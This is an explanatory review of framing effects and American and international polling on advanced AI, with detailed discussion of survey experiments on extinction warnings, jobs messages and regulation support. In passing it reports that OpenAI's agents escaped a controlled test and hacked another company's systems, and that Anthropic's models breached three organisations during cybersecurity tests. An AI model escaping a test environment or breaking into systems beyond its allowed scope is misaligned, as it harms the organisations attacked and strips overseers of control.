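# Communicating about advanced AI to different audiences: framing, trust and risk perception

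## What does it mean to frame a message about advanced AI?

Communicating about advanced AI means explaining to people outside the field what AI systems can do, what they may soon be able to do, and what could go wrong. Researchers, companies, campaigners, teachers and journalists all do this. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 medical questions correctly. A writer can report that it is right nine times in ten, or that it gets one answer in ten wrong. Both statements are true, but a reader of the second may well hesitate longer before taking the chatbot's advice. Social scientists call the choice between such versions framing. A framing effect is a change in belief or preference caused by how someone presents information or which aspect of it they stress.

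### Equivalence and emphasis

The chatbot example is a case of equivalence framing, which means stating the same fact in two logically equivalent ways. In the best-known demonstration, in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option. Because the programmes had the same outcomes in both versions,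 Tversky and Kahneman attributed the 50-point difference to the wording.

Estimates of AI risk can be framed the same way. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A writer could just as correctly report that he gives humanity a less than 90% chance of avoiding that outcome, which is equivalent but sounds almost reassuring.

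Most messages about AI differ in their emphasis framing, which means stressing one aspect of a subject over others. A message that stresses AI's effect on jobs, for example, contains different information from one that stresses its effect on medicine. In the standard account, which the communication scholar Robert Entman gave in 1993, a person frames a situation by picking out some parts of it and making them more noticeable. This promotes a view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it.

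Two writers can frame the same event differently without either saying anything false. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed in the summer of 2026 that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had known at first. One writer can present this as a security lapse, for which the remedy is a tighter test environment. Another can present it as a loss of control over software that acts on its own, in which case the remedy might be to stop building stronger versions.

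Political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, who reviewed the research in 2007, used the example of a hate group that wants to hold a rally. Far more people would allow the rally after being reminded of the importance of free speech than after being reminded of the risk of violence. They argue that emphasizing a consideration can sway people only if they already understand it, have it in mind at that moment and find it relevant to the question. A warning about AI "agents" will therefore have little effect on someone who doesn't know what an agent is.

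Some framing effects look like mistakes by the audience, but others may reflect learning. People seem to make a mistake in the disease problem, since nobody has a good reason to want the certain option under one description and the gamble under the other. Even there, a careful reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions are not quite equal. There is much less reason to call the effects of emphasis framing mistakes. Someone who had never thought about AI and employment, reads an article about it and comes away more worried may have learned something. A survey that records her change of mind cannot by itself show whether the article informed her or pushed her.

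### Risk perception: dread and unfamiliarity

Much of the research on AI messages measures risk perception, which is how likely and how serious a person judges a danger to be. These judgements often differ from death statistics. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who summarised years of this work in 1987, had people rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how voluntary the exposure is and how quickly the harm appears. The ratings varied mainly along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dangers score high on dread when they feel uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed, and high on unfamiliarity when they are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists and slow to take effect. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions and bicycles low on both. Dread was more closely related than unfamiliarity to how risky lay people thought a hazard was and how strictly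 they wanted governments to regulate it.

Recent polls do not use Slovic's scales, but they allow a rough guess at where AI belongs. It looks high on dread. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll that asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"; 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser, who writes for the data publication Our World in Data, concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That overstates the result a little, because a person can be somewhat concerned about an outcome she considers very improbable, and the word "potentially" makes it easy to agree. Still, pollsters ask this question about few technologies.

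Unfamiliarity is harder to judge, because "AI" now refers both to everyday products and to systems that are only forecast. In a Gallup survey that Cave reported on for the New York Times in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*, only 32% of Americans had never tried AI. Familiarity seems to go with less worry, since 68% of daily users in the United States were worried, against 80% of less frequent users. But people who had never used AI came in between, at 74%, so worry does not fall steadily as use rises. The survey also doesn't show whether use reduces worry. David Brancaccio, who discussed a similar pattern in another survey in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, could not tell whether use builds trust or whether optimists about technology use more of it. And even someone who knows a chatbot well has no experience of a system that could run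 a company or design a pathogen, so a message about such a system concerns something unfamiliar, even though it also uses the word "AI".

### How a survey experiment works

Researchers usually test whether a message changes risk perception by running a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different messages and compare their answers. In a hypothetical experiment, a team recruits 2,000 adults and randomly assigns half to read an article about AI replacing office workers and half to read an article of the same length about gardening. Everyone then answers the question "Are you worried about AI?" In the gardening group, 42% say yes, compared with 48% in the jobs group.

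Because participants were assigned to the two groups at random, the groups should differ only by chance in age, politics, temperament and other traits. The 6-percentage-point difference between them therefore estimates the article's effect. It can also be reported as an increase of about 14%, since 6 is about 14% of 42, but that makes the effect look larger. Percentage points are safer. Out of every 100 people who read the jobs article, about 6 more expressed worry than would have done so otherwise. This does not mean that each reader became 6% more worried. The article may have made 10 readers in 100 worried, while its shrill tone put off 4 who would otherwise have worried. The experiment measures only the net change.

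The 6-point difference is still subject to random variation. With 1,000 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. With 200 in each group, it would run from about minus 4 to 16, so the team could not rule out that the article had no effect.

The choice of comparison group matters as much. If the second group had read about AI discovering new medicines, that article might have lowered worry while the first one raised it, and the gap would combine the two effects. A large difference between a frightening message and a cheerful one could appear even if one of them had no effect on its own. Respondents in such studies also read the text because they are paid to, and they usually answer a minute later. In ordinary life, the same person might skip the article, or read it and see a rebuttal the next morning.

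A before-and-after survey asks the same people the same questions before and after they see a message. It is cheaper but much easier to misread. If worry rises from 42% to 48%, the message may have caused the increase. Respondents may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, or, if days passed between the two rounds, the news may have changed. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell these explanations apart.

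### Why AI is an awkward subject

AI raises some difficulties that a disease or a bicycle does not, and one is how quickly it changes. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls it a "fast-moving and shape-shifting topic". Capabilities change within months, so a leaflet that accurately lists what AI cannot do may be wrong by the time a school hands it out. People's idea of AI changes too. In a British survey from 2019 or earlier, a quarter of respondents thought AI simply meant robots, and in an American one from 2018 only 28% recognised Netflix or Amazon recommendations as AI. Many people now picture a chatbot, so a message tested on the earlier audience was in effect about something different.

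Expert disagreement makes it hard to say what an accurate message about AI would contain, whereas a writer can look up the consensus for most health warnings. McClain and Park (2026) point out in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that many economists warn of job losses from AI while others argue that it creates jobs. Experts disagree even more about extinction. Hubinger puts the probability above 10% within a decade, while other prominent researchers regard the scenario as fanciful. Dreksler and colleagues add that experts do not agree on what counts as AI.

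Advanced AI also has no precedent. A doctor who tells a patient that an operation has a 10% mortality rate can point to past operations. Nobody has a record of past civilisations that built advanced AI, so a 10% estimate of existential risk (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future) expresses one person's judgement. The two figures look alike in print, so including the estimate makes it seem more precise than it is, but a message that omits it doesn't tell readers how large the writer thinks the risk is.

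### American opinion in late 2026

Any new message about AI reaches people who already have opinions, and in the United States those opinions lean towards worry. The Pew Research Center has the longest run of comparable figures. McClain and Park report that 52% of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 9% felt more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the share went from 38% to 52%. The overall share has barely changed since, although concern has kept rising among adults under 30.

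The 2026 edition of Chapman University's yearly survey of Americans' fears produced the more dramatic headline, Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*. AI harming the political process ranked third, at 51.9%, and AI hurting the economy was also in the top ten, at 49.7%. The article cautions that the margin of error is 3.79 points, so the order of the fears from third to tenth place is uncertain.

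AI's jump into the top ten also owes a good deal to changes in the rest of the list. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025) ranked AI replacing people in the workforce 17th. The alphabetical list of the same results, Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), puts the share who feared it at 49.2%. The next year, a differently worded item about AI ranked seventh with 49.7%. Several fears unrelated to AI had become less common in the meantime, including the perennial leader, corrupt government officials, which fell from 69.1% to 61.1%.

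Both surveys predate recent news of break-ins by AI models. Chapman collected its data in the spring, according to Marketplace, and Pew finished in June. OpenAI's agents carried out their break-in in July. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Before these incidents, most people had encountered the idea of AI acting against its makers' wishes only in films. Readers can now connect a warning about it to a news story. Survey experiments from 2024 or 2025 measured the effect of such warnings on people who had not seen this news, so their results may not hold now.

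The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults for the news agency Reuters in a four-day online poll that ended on 20 September. The Straits Times carries the results: 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, against 13% who thought it would be bad. When Ipsos set safe and responsible development against staying ahead of the rest of the world, respondents preferred safety by 73% to 23%. (A separate 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, which concerns trust in the companies as much as the technology.)

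The figures give little support for the idea that the incidents caused this mood. Reuters describes the 39% in September as the highest since it began asking in March, but the August figure was 36%. The September poll alone has a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could be chance. Pew's numbers show that the concern existed well before July.

### How much the question decides

Polls are also messages, in that respondents react to the wording and the answer options, and AI polls vary widely in both. Roser compared five high-quality American surveys from 2026 to see how much the results depended on the question. The table shows three of them and two British surveys from May 2023 that Dreksler and colleagues list.

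| Survey | Answers on offer | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, US, June 2026 | More concerned, more excited, or both equally | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, US, May 2026 | More harm, more good, or equal amounts | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, US, March 2026 | More harm or more good | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| YouGov, UK, May 2023 | Pessimistic, optimistic, or neither | 35% | 34% | 19% |
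| Office for National Statistics, UK, May 2023 | Scale from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive) | 27% | 32% | 41% |

Many people who would otherwise pick a side choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. Only 9% of Americans gave a positive answer about AI in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which let them say "both", compared with 34% in the Quinnipiac survey, which did not. Roser's main conclusion still holds, because negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five American surveys. But the two British surveys from the same month had opposite results, with pessimists leading by 16 points in one and optimists by 14 in the other.

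A writer can frame a single set of survey answers by choosing which figures to report. Dreksler and colleagues discuss a survey of British adults in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits. Reported alone, that figure suggests low pessimism. But only 14% saw more benefits than risks, so pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one. Another 43% saw risks and benefits as equal, which makes the typical respondent ambivalent. The 39% and 11% in the Reuters/Ipsos result also leave out half of the respondents, whom Reuters describes as unsure or not answering. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports very similar figures (35% negative, 10% positive), but there a majority called AI's impact mixed. If the Reuters question also offered that answer, the remaining half of its respondents did have a view.

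The subject of a survey question matters as well as its answers, and a campaigner and a company spokesman could each find an accurate figure to support their message. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. In the same month, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. The gap was wider in a British survey cited in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), in which 64% expected robotics and AI to cause net job losses and 14% worried about their own current job.

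Pollsters take precautions against these problems. The Pew Research Center (2026) swaps the order of "more excited" and "more concerned" between respondents so that neither gains from coming first. But Pew has changed the question's wording. In 2021, as Roser points out, it introduced the question with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but it treats those answers as part of the same trend. It is uncertain whether such a change affects the answers. Dreksler and colleagues warn that small differences in terminology can produce very different responses, yet their longer review cites a 2018 study that found little difference between asking about AI, robots or both.

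These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the surveys also reached different groups of people. Roser excluded polls that anyone can join online because in one of them 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew got 3% for the same question on a randomly recruited panel. To measure the effect of wording, a pollster has to assign two wordings at random within one sample. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no study that had done this systematically for the common questions about general attitudes to AI.

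### A different mood elsewhere

American worry is unusual by international standards, at least on one set of questions. Gallup, working with Microsoft (which sells AI products), interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern overall. According to Cave, on average 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. More than 90% in China and Vietnam expected AI mostly to improve daily life. Cave reports that positive emotions led in 34 of the countries, and Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) lists the exceptions as the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The press accounts disagree about one American figure, 36%, which Cave gives as the share who see AI as mostly helpful and Crónica gives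 as the share who answered negatively.

The Pew Research Center's international results look quite different. Across 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally both. The surveys covered different countries and years, but they also asked different questions. Pew made people weigh excitement against concern, while Gallup let them report several feelings and counted curiosity as positive, though many people are curious about things that frighten them. According to Crónica, Gallup also asked about AI's future impact only if adults had heard of AI, and in Malawi just 12% had. Some such filter is hard to avoid because, as Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another. But it means that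 the figures for some countries describe a small and probably well-connected minority.

Gallup's researchers speak of a "worried West" because the seven high-income Western countries in the survey dominated the ranking of concern. The label may be too broad, because English is a main or official language in all of them except the Netherlands. The other six were the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, New Zealand and Malta. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* divides Western countries by language instead.

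Husan Chahal, a researcher at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told Cave that the contrast may exist because many governments, especially in Asia, present AI primarily as a tool for economic development. That would be emphasis framing on a national scale. Nobody has tested this explanation, and incomes, job markets and trust in government also differ between these countries. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the senior scientist behind the survey, has acknowledged that Gallup cannot yet explain the pattern, according to The Insider.

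## Do messages about AI's dangers or benefits change what people believe?

Several teams have run survey experiments with short texts that stress either AI's dangers or its benefits. Opinions usually moved in the direction of the text, though often not far. One team used this method to test whether, as some have long argued, warnings of extinction make people care less about the damage AI already does.

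### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public debate on risk, quotes the editorial as an example of the view that existential risk gets too much attention. These critics think it draws attention away from present harms, meaning damage AI already does or is about to do, such as discrimination, misinformation, job loss and harm to users' mental health.

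The claim that warnings about extinction distract from AI's current harms has supporters who agree on little else. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, sees the warnings as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, wanted attention on current problems rather than futuristic predictions. Meta builds large AI models and might well prefer to avoid rules aimed at future ones. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American for focusing on real harms over "end-of-humanity hype", and objected that too many AI publications come from corporate laboratories. Britain's House of Lords called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the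 United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, it helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to aim their proposals at future systems. If it does all this, the argument goes, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues find the first step weak. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the rise in concern, and extra money could pay for work on both kinds of problem. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

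None of the four effects concerns what ordinary people worry about, but a version of the claim does. Reading that AI might end humanity may make people think a biased hiring program is less important than they did before. A survey experiment can test this.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They recruited respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American respondents. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

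Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone or politics.

Respondents then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1 they said how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

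The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they also calculated stricter P values that adjust for the number of tests.

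| What respondents rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
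| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made existential risk seem slightly more credible, raising ratings by 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of the distance between the lowest and highest answers. In Study 1, the same headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing present harms, rather than distracting people from them. Perhaps any reminder that AI is powerful makes all its dangers seem more plausible. The control group read nothing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of extinction warnings from the effect of reading about AI.

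One result supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. This difference is clearly significant before adjustment and narrowly misses significance after it. Study 3 did not reproduce it. Its P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is compatible with at most a small distraction effect. Chance alone would rarely produce two estimates so far apart, but the studies also differed in design. Respondents each rated one randomly chosen present harm in Study 2 and all of them in Study 3. Study 3 also had no British respondents, so it could not have detected a dip confined to Britain. Study 3 was larger and deserves more weight, but "no consistent evidence of distraction" still describes the three experiments better than the flat denial in the article's title.

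In Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential risks, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd, since a catastrophe for humanity ought to count as worse than biased software. A ten-point scale may leave too little room at the top to express the difference.

### Worry is not the same as attention

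Respondents rated each concern separately, so they could give both job losses and extinction a nine without having to choose between them. The distraction claim is about limited resources, such as a regulator's staff or a newspaper's front page, where more for one subject can mean less for another. A ranking comes closer to this situation because only one problem can come first. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in the first two studies, by impact in Study 1 and by both impact and likelihood in Study 2, but the published article bases its conclusion on the separate ratings.

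Public accounts of the result have claimed more than those ratings support. Hoes wrote when she announced the article that people "consistently prioritize current threats" over "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, objects to the phrase "sci-fi doom" but concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Yet a person can think extinction unlikely and still want her government to deal with it first, just as people insure their houses against fires they think unlikely. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

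The experiments also can't show how governments respond. A minister's attention may shift even if voters' worries don't change. Two events in late 2023 point in different directions. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with discrimination, fraud and privacy as well as threats to national security. A few days later, at the British government's AI Safety Summit, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, and one covered harm to society. The organisers had explained that other national and international bodies were already working on present harms. Critics could reasonably say that the summit distracted from those harms, and defenders that it divided the work with other bodies.

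Likewise, finding out whether press stories about extinction displace stories about discrimination would require counting them. The volume has changed since the experiments. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, posted a warning that AI could kill everyone, and it passed 100 million views within days (Fortune, 2026). A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in the same month as Study 2, drew 6.1 million. Reading five headlines in a paid survey does not closely approximate weeks of coverage on that scale.

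### Beliefs closest to the message move most

Most other experiments have used messages about more immediate subjects, although Hou and colleagues also tested articles about catastrophe in a study mainly about human-like language. In an early example, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman and colleagues ran an experiment within a nationally representative American survey. People who read a text describing AI as social progress supported it more than those who read one describing it as a Pandora's box. Adding pictures of friendly assistants or menacing film robots made no difference.

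Later experiments show how far such an effect spreads. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news, bad news or nothing about AI and the environment. The good news was that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The bad news was that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. The study, which had public research funding, also varied whether the text cited a scientist or a news article. The choice of source made almost no difference.

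The control group's average answer was 8.5 on a scale from −100 (AI will affect the environment negatively) to 100 (positively). Reading the good news raised the average by 20.5 points, and reading the bad news lowered it by 29.4. These are large shifts, even on a 200-point scale, perhaps because few respondents had a firm opinion. Readers of every text felt less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, and Brodeur and colleagues suspect that many had never tried to reconcile AI's energy use with its possible savings.

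The effects were smaller on broader questions. The bad news lowered expectations of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points. It also lowered expectations for respondents' own lives and work by about 6 points each, but those two results disappear without control variables such as previous AI use. The good news had no clear effect on any of the three. It raised support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points, while the bad news raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4. The good news may have had the larger effect on policy support because it matched the question more closely, rather than because it was positive. Both the good news and the subsidy question were about buildings, whereas the bad news was about AI in general.

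In an experiment on industrial robots, the effect of framing shrank even more sharply between people's ratings of the message and their general opinions. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave 1,151 people one of six invented newspaper articles about robots that work alongside factory staff. The sample matched the German working population in age and gender. The articles covered jobs, workers' autonomy or safety, and each topic had a favourable and an unfavourable version. Readers' ratings of the two versions differed by 69 percentage points on whether the article was positive or negative and by 59 points on whether it was reassuring or frightening.

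When participants rated such robots in general, the gaps were much smaller. Those who had read a favourable article rated the robots' safety at 61.4%, against 55.8% for those who had read an unfavourable one. The gap was 3.2 points for the robots' overall value and 2.0 for their benefits. The preprint calls the safety measure "perceived risk", but its survey items show that higher scores meant safer. There was no control group, so each gap combines the effects of both versions.

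Brauner and colleagues describe their articles as emphasis framing, but the label doesn't quite fit. Robots could reduce severe injuries by 30% in the favourable safety article and increase them by 30% in the unfavourable one. A reader who believed either of these contradictory claims would have a good reason to change her mind, which makes it more striking that opinions of the robots differed so little.

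In the preprint, Brauner and colleagues also make the bolder claim that, after people read an unfavourable article, risk is often a "dealbreaker" that even large benefits cannot offset. This would matter to their practical advice, which aims to help companies communicate in ways that make workers accept robots. But the claim needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the statistics may show the reverse. The same coefficient for perceived risk has a minus sign in one table and a plus sign in another. If higher scores meant safer rather than riskier, as the averages suggest, then benefits counted for more among readers who thought the robots dangerous.

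### Messages about work, and what people do next

The largest of these experiments, by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), was about jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The team, based mainly at Italian universities and funded by the Province of Bolzano, wanted to know why political parties say so little about AI. They wrote three statements attributed to a fictitious politician. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and combined the other two statements' predictions and promises. A control group read no statement.

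In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Here too, the statements had larger effects on answers closer to their content. The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who mentioned job losses in their reasons by 12.1 points, but no statement significantly changed how likely respondents thought they were to lose their own jobs to the technology.

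The statements mostly changed the views of people who initially disagreed with them. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among respondents who were already pessimistic about AI and work, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. This pattern would appear if people were hearing arguments they had not considered, but also if respondents with strong opinions had no room to move further in the same direction.

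Battiston and colleagues also measured willingness to act by offering respondents three Change.org petitions, one to match each statement. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement reduced willingness by 3 percentage points and the balanced statement by 3.5, mostly among people who had no clear opinion beforehand. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect. The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is therefore accurate only for the optimistic and balanced statements.

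### Days later, and in competition

All these effects come from reading a message once, and most of the researchers measured them within minutes. Battiston and colleagues, the exception, questioned 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any specific policy. This second survey was smaller, with about 750 people per group if the groups shrank evenly. That gave it a good chance of detecting the original 6.7-point effect, but not one half that size. Events between the surveys, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government, may also have affected the answers. Even so, the simplest explanation is that most of the effect had gone.

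Hoes and Gilardi did not follow up with their respondents, and both Brodeur and colleagues and Brauner and colleagues leave how long effects last and what repeated exposure does to future research. Brauner and colleagues add that long-running media stories might gradually influence people in a way that one article does not. A panel survey by Brewer and colleagues (2022) tentatively supports this, since people's use of technology news predicted how their support for AI changed over time. But people choose their own news, and the opinions of those who seek out technology coverage might have changed differently even without it.

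Outside a survey, people also hear opposing messages. In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Chong and Druckman gave people opposing frames at the same time and found that equally strong ones tended to cancel each other out. When they later separated the messages in time, people leaned towards whichever they had read last, because the influence of the earlier one had faded. These findings suggest that one-sided experiments will often exaggerate a message's effect in a real debate, and that a message that arrives just before a vote may matter more than a better one a month earlier.

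Only two of the experiments on AI come close to testing how people respond to competing messages. Bingaman and colleagues designed theirs partly to study competing frames, although the result they highlight is the difference between the two one-sided texts. In the jobs experiment, the balanced statement gave the same reader both cases. It raised demand for intervention by 4 points, whereas averaging the effects of the optimistic and pessimistic arguments would have given about 2. The pessimistic arguments may have been stronger, or the promise of two kinds of policy may have made intervention sound attractive. Either way, one politician weighing both sides is different from two attacking each other. In the Zurich, environment and robot experiments, each respondent saw only one kind of message.

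None of these experiments reports a test of whether respondents guessed its purpose and answered to please the researchers. Brodeur and colleagues excluded people who could not name AI and the environment as the study's subjects, so everyone in their results knew the topic, though not necessarily the hypothesis. Someone who has just read about AI's electricity use could easily guess which answer is expected when asked to rate AI's effect on the environment.

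The petitions give some reason to think that respondents were not just trying to please the researchers. If they had been, those who read the pessimistic statement would have offered to sign the pessimistic petition, and that did not happen. But the petitions also show that people may not do what they say they will do in a survey. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% signed the real petition, which was linked at the end of the survey.

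## Which messages make people want action on AI risk?

A message can make people more worried about AI without making them support stricter laws or ask politicians for them. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may still oppose regulating it, perhaps because she expects the government to do it badly. Even people who support regulation may go years without mentioning it to a politician. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement raised demand for political intervention but did not significantly change willingness to sign a petition.

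Some surveys measure perceived risk and policy support separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has respondents rate AI from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk), and asks separately how far they agree that it requires regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) also distinguishes soft from strong regulation, since people may agree that AI needs rules but disagree about how strict they should be. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of how survey answers relate to one another, suggests why people can worry about AI without supporting new rules. Support for legal rules depended largely on whether respondents thought existing policy went far enough. Someone who fears AI but believes the European Union has already dealt with it has little reason to ask for more laws.

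### Fear, hope and the belief that rules can work

Johanna Roniger measured several of these outcomes in one survey experiment, for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Lightspeed Grants, a programme that funds work on humanity's long-term future, paid for it. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article dealt only with these dangers, the hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

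| Outcome | Article with the largest effect | Feelings and beliefs that went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Fear, then mixed, then hope | Feeling afraid, finding the article credible |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | Hope, but the three articles did not differ significantly | Feeling afraid, believing that regulation would work, finding the article credible |
| Support for a six-month pause in AI development | Fear | Feeling afraid; feeling hopeful went with less support |
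| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Fear and hope, both with small effects | Any strong emotion |

Participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. If the four groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the increase of 7 percentage points is about 3 to 11. The article did raise perceived risk, but only modestly, since about nine in ten of its readers still chose a rating below 7.

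Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, a question taken from an April 2023 poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. All three articles raised support significantly above the control group's. The hope article raised it most, but its lead over the other two could be due to chance.

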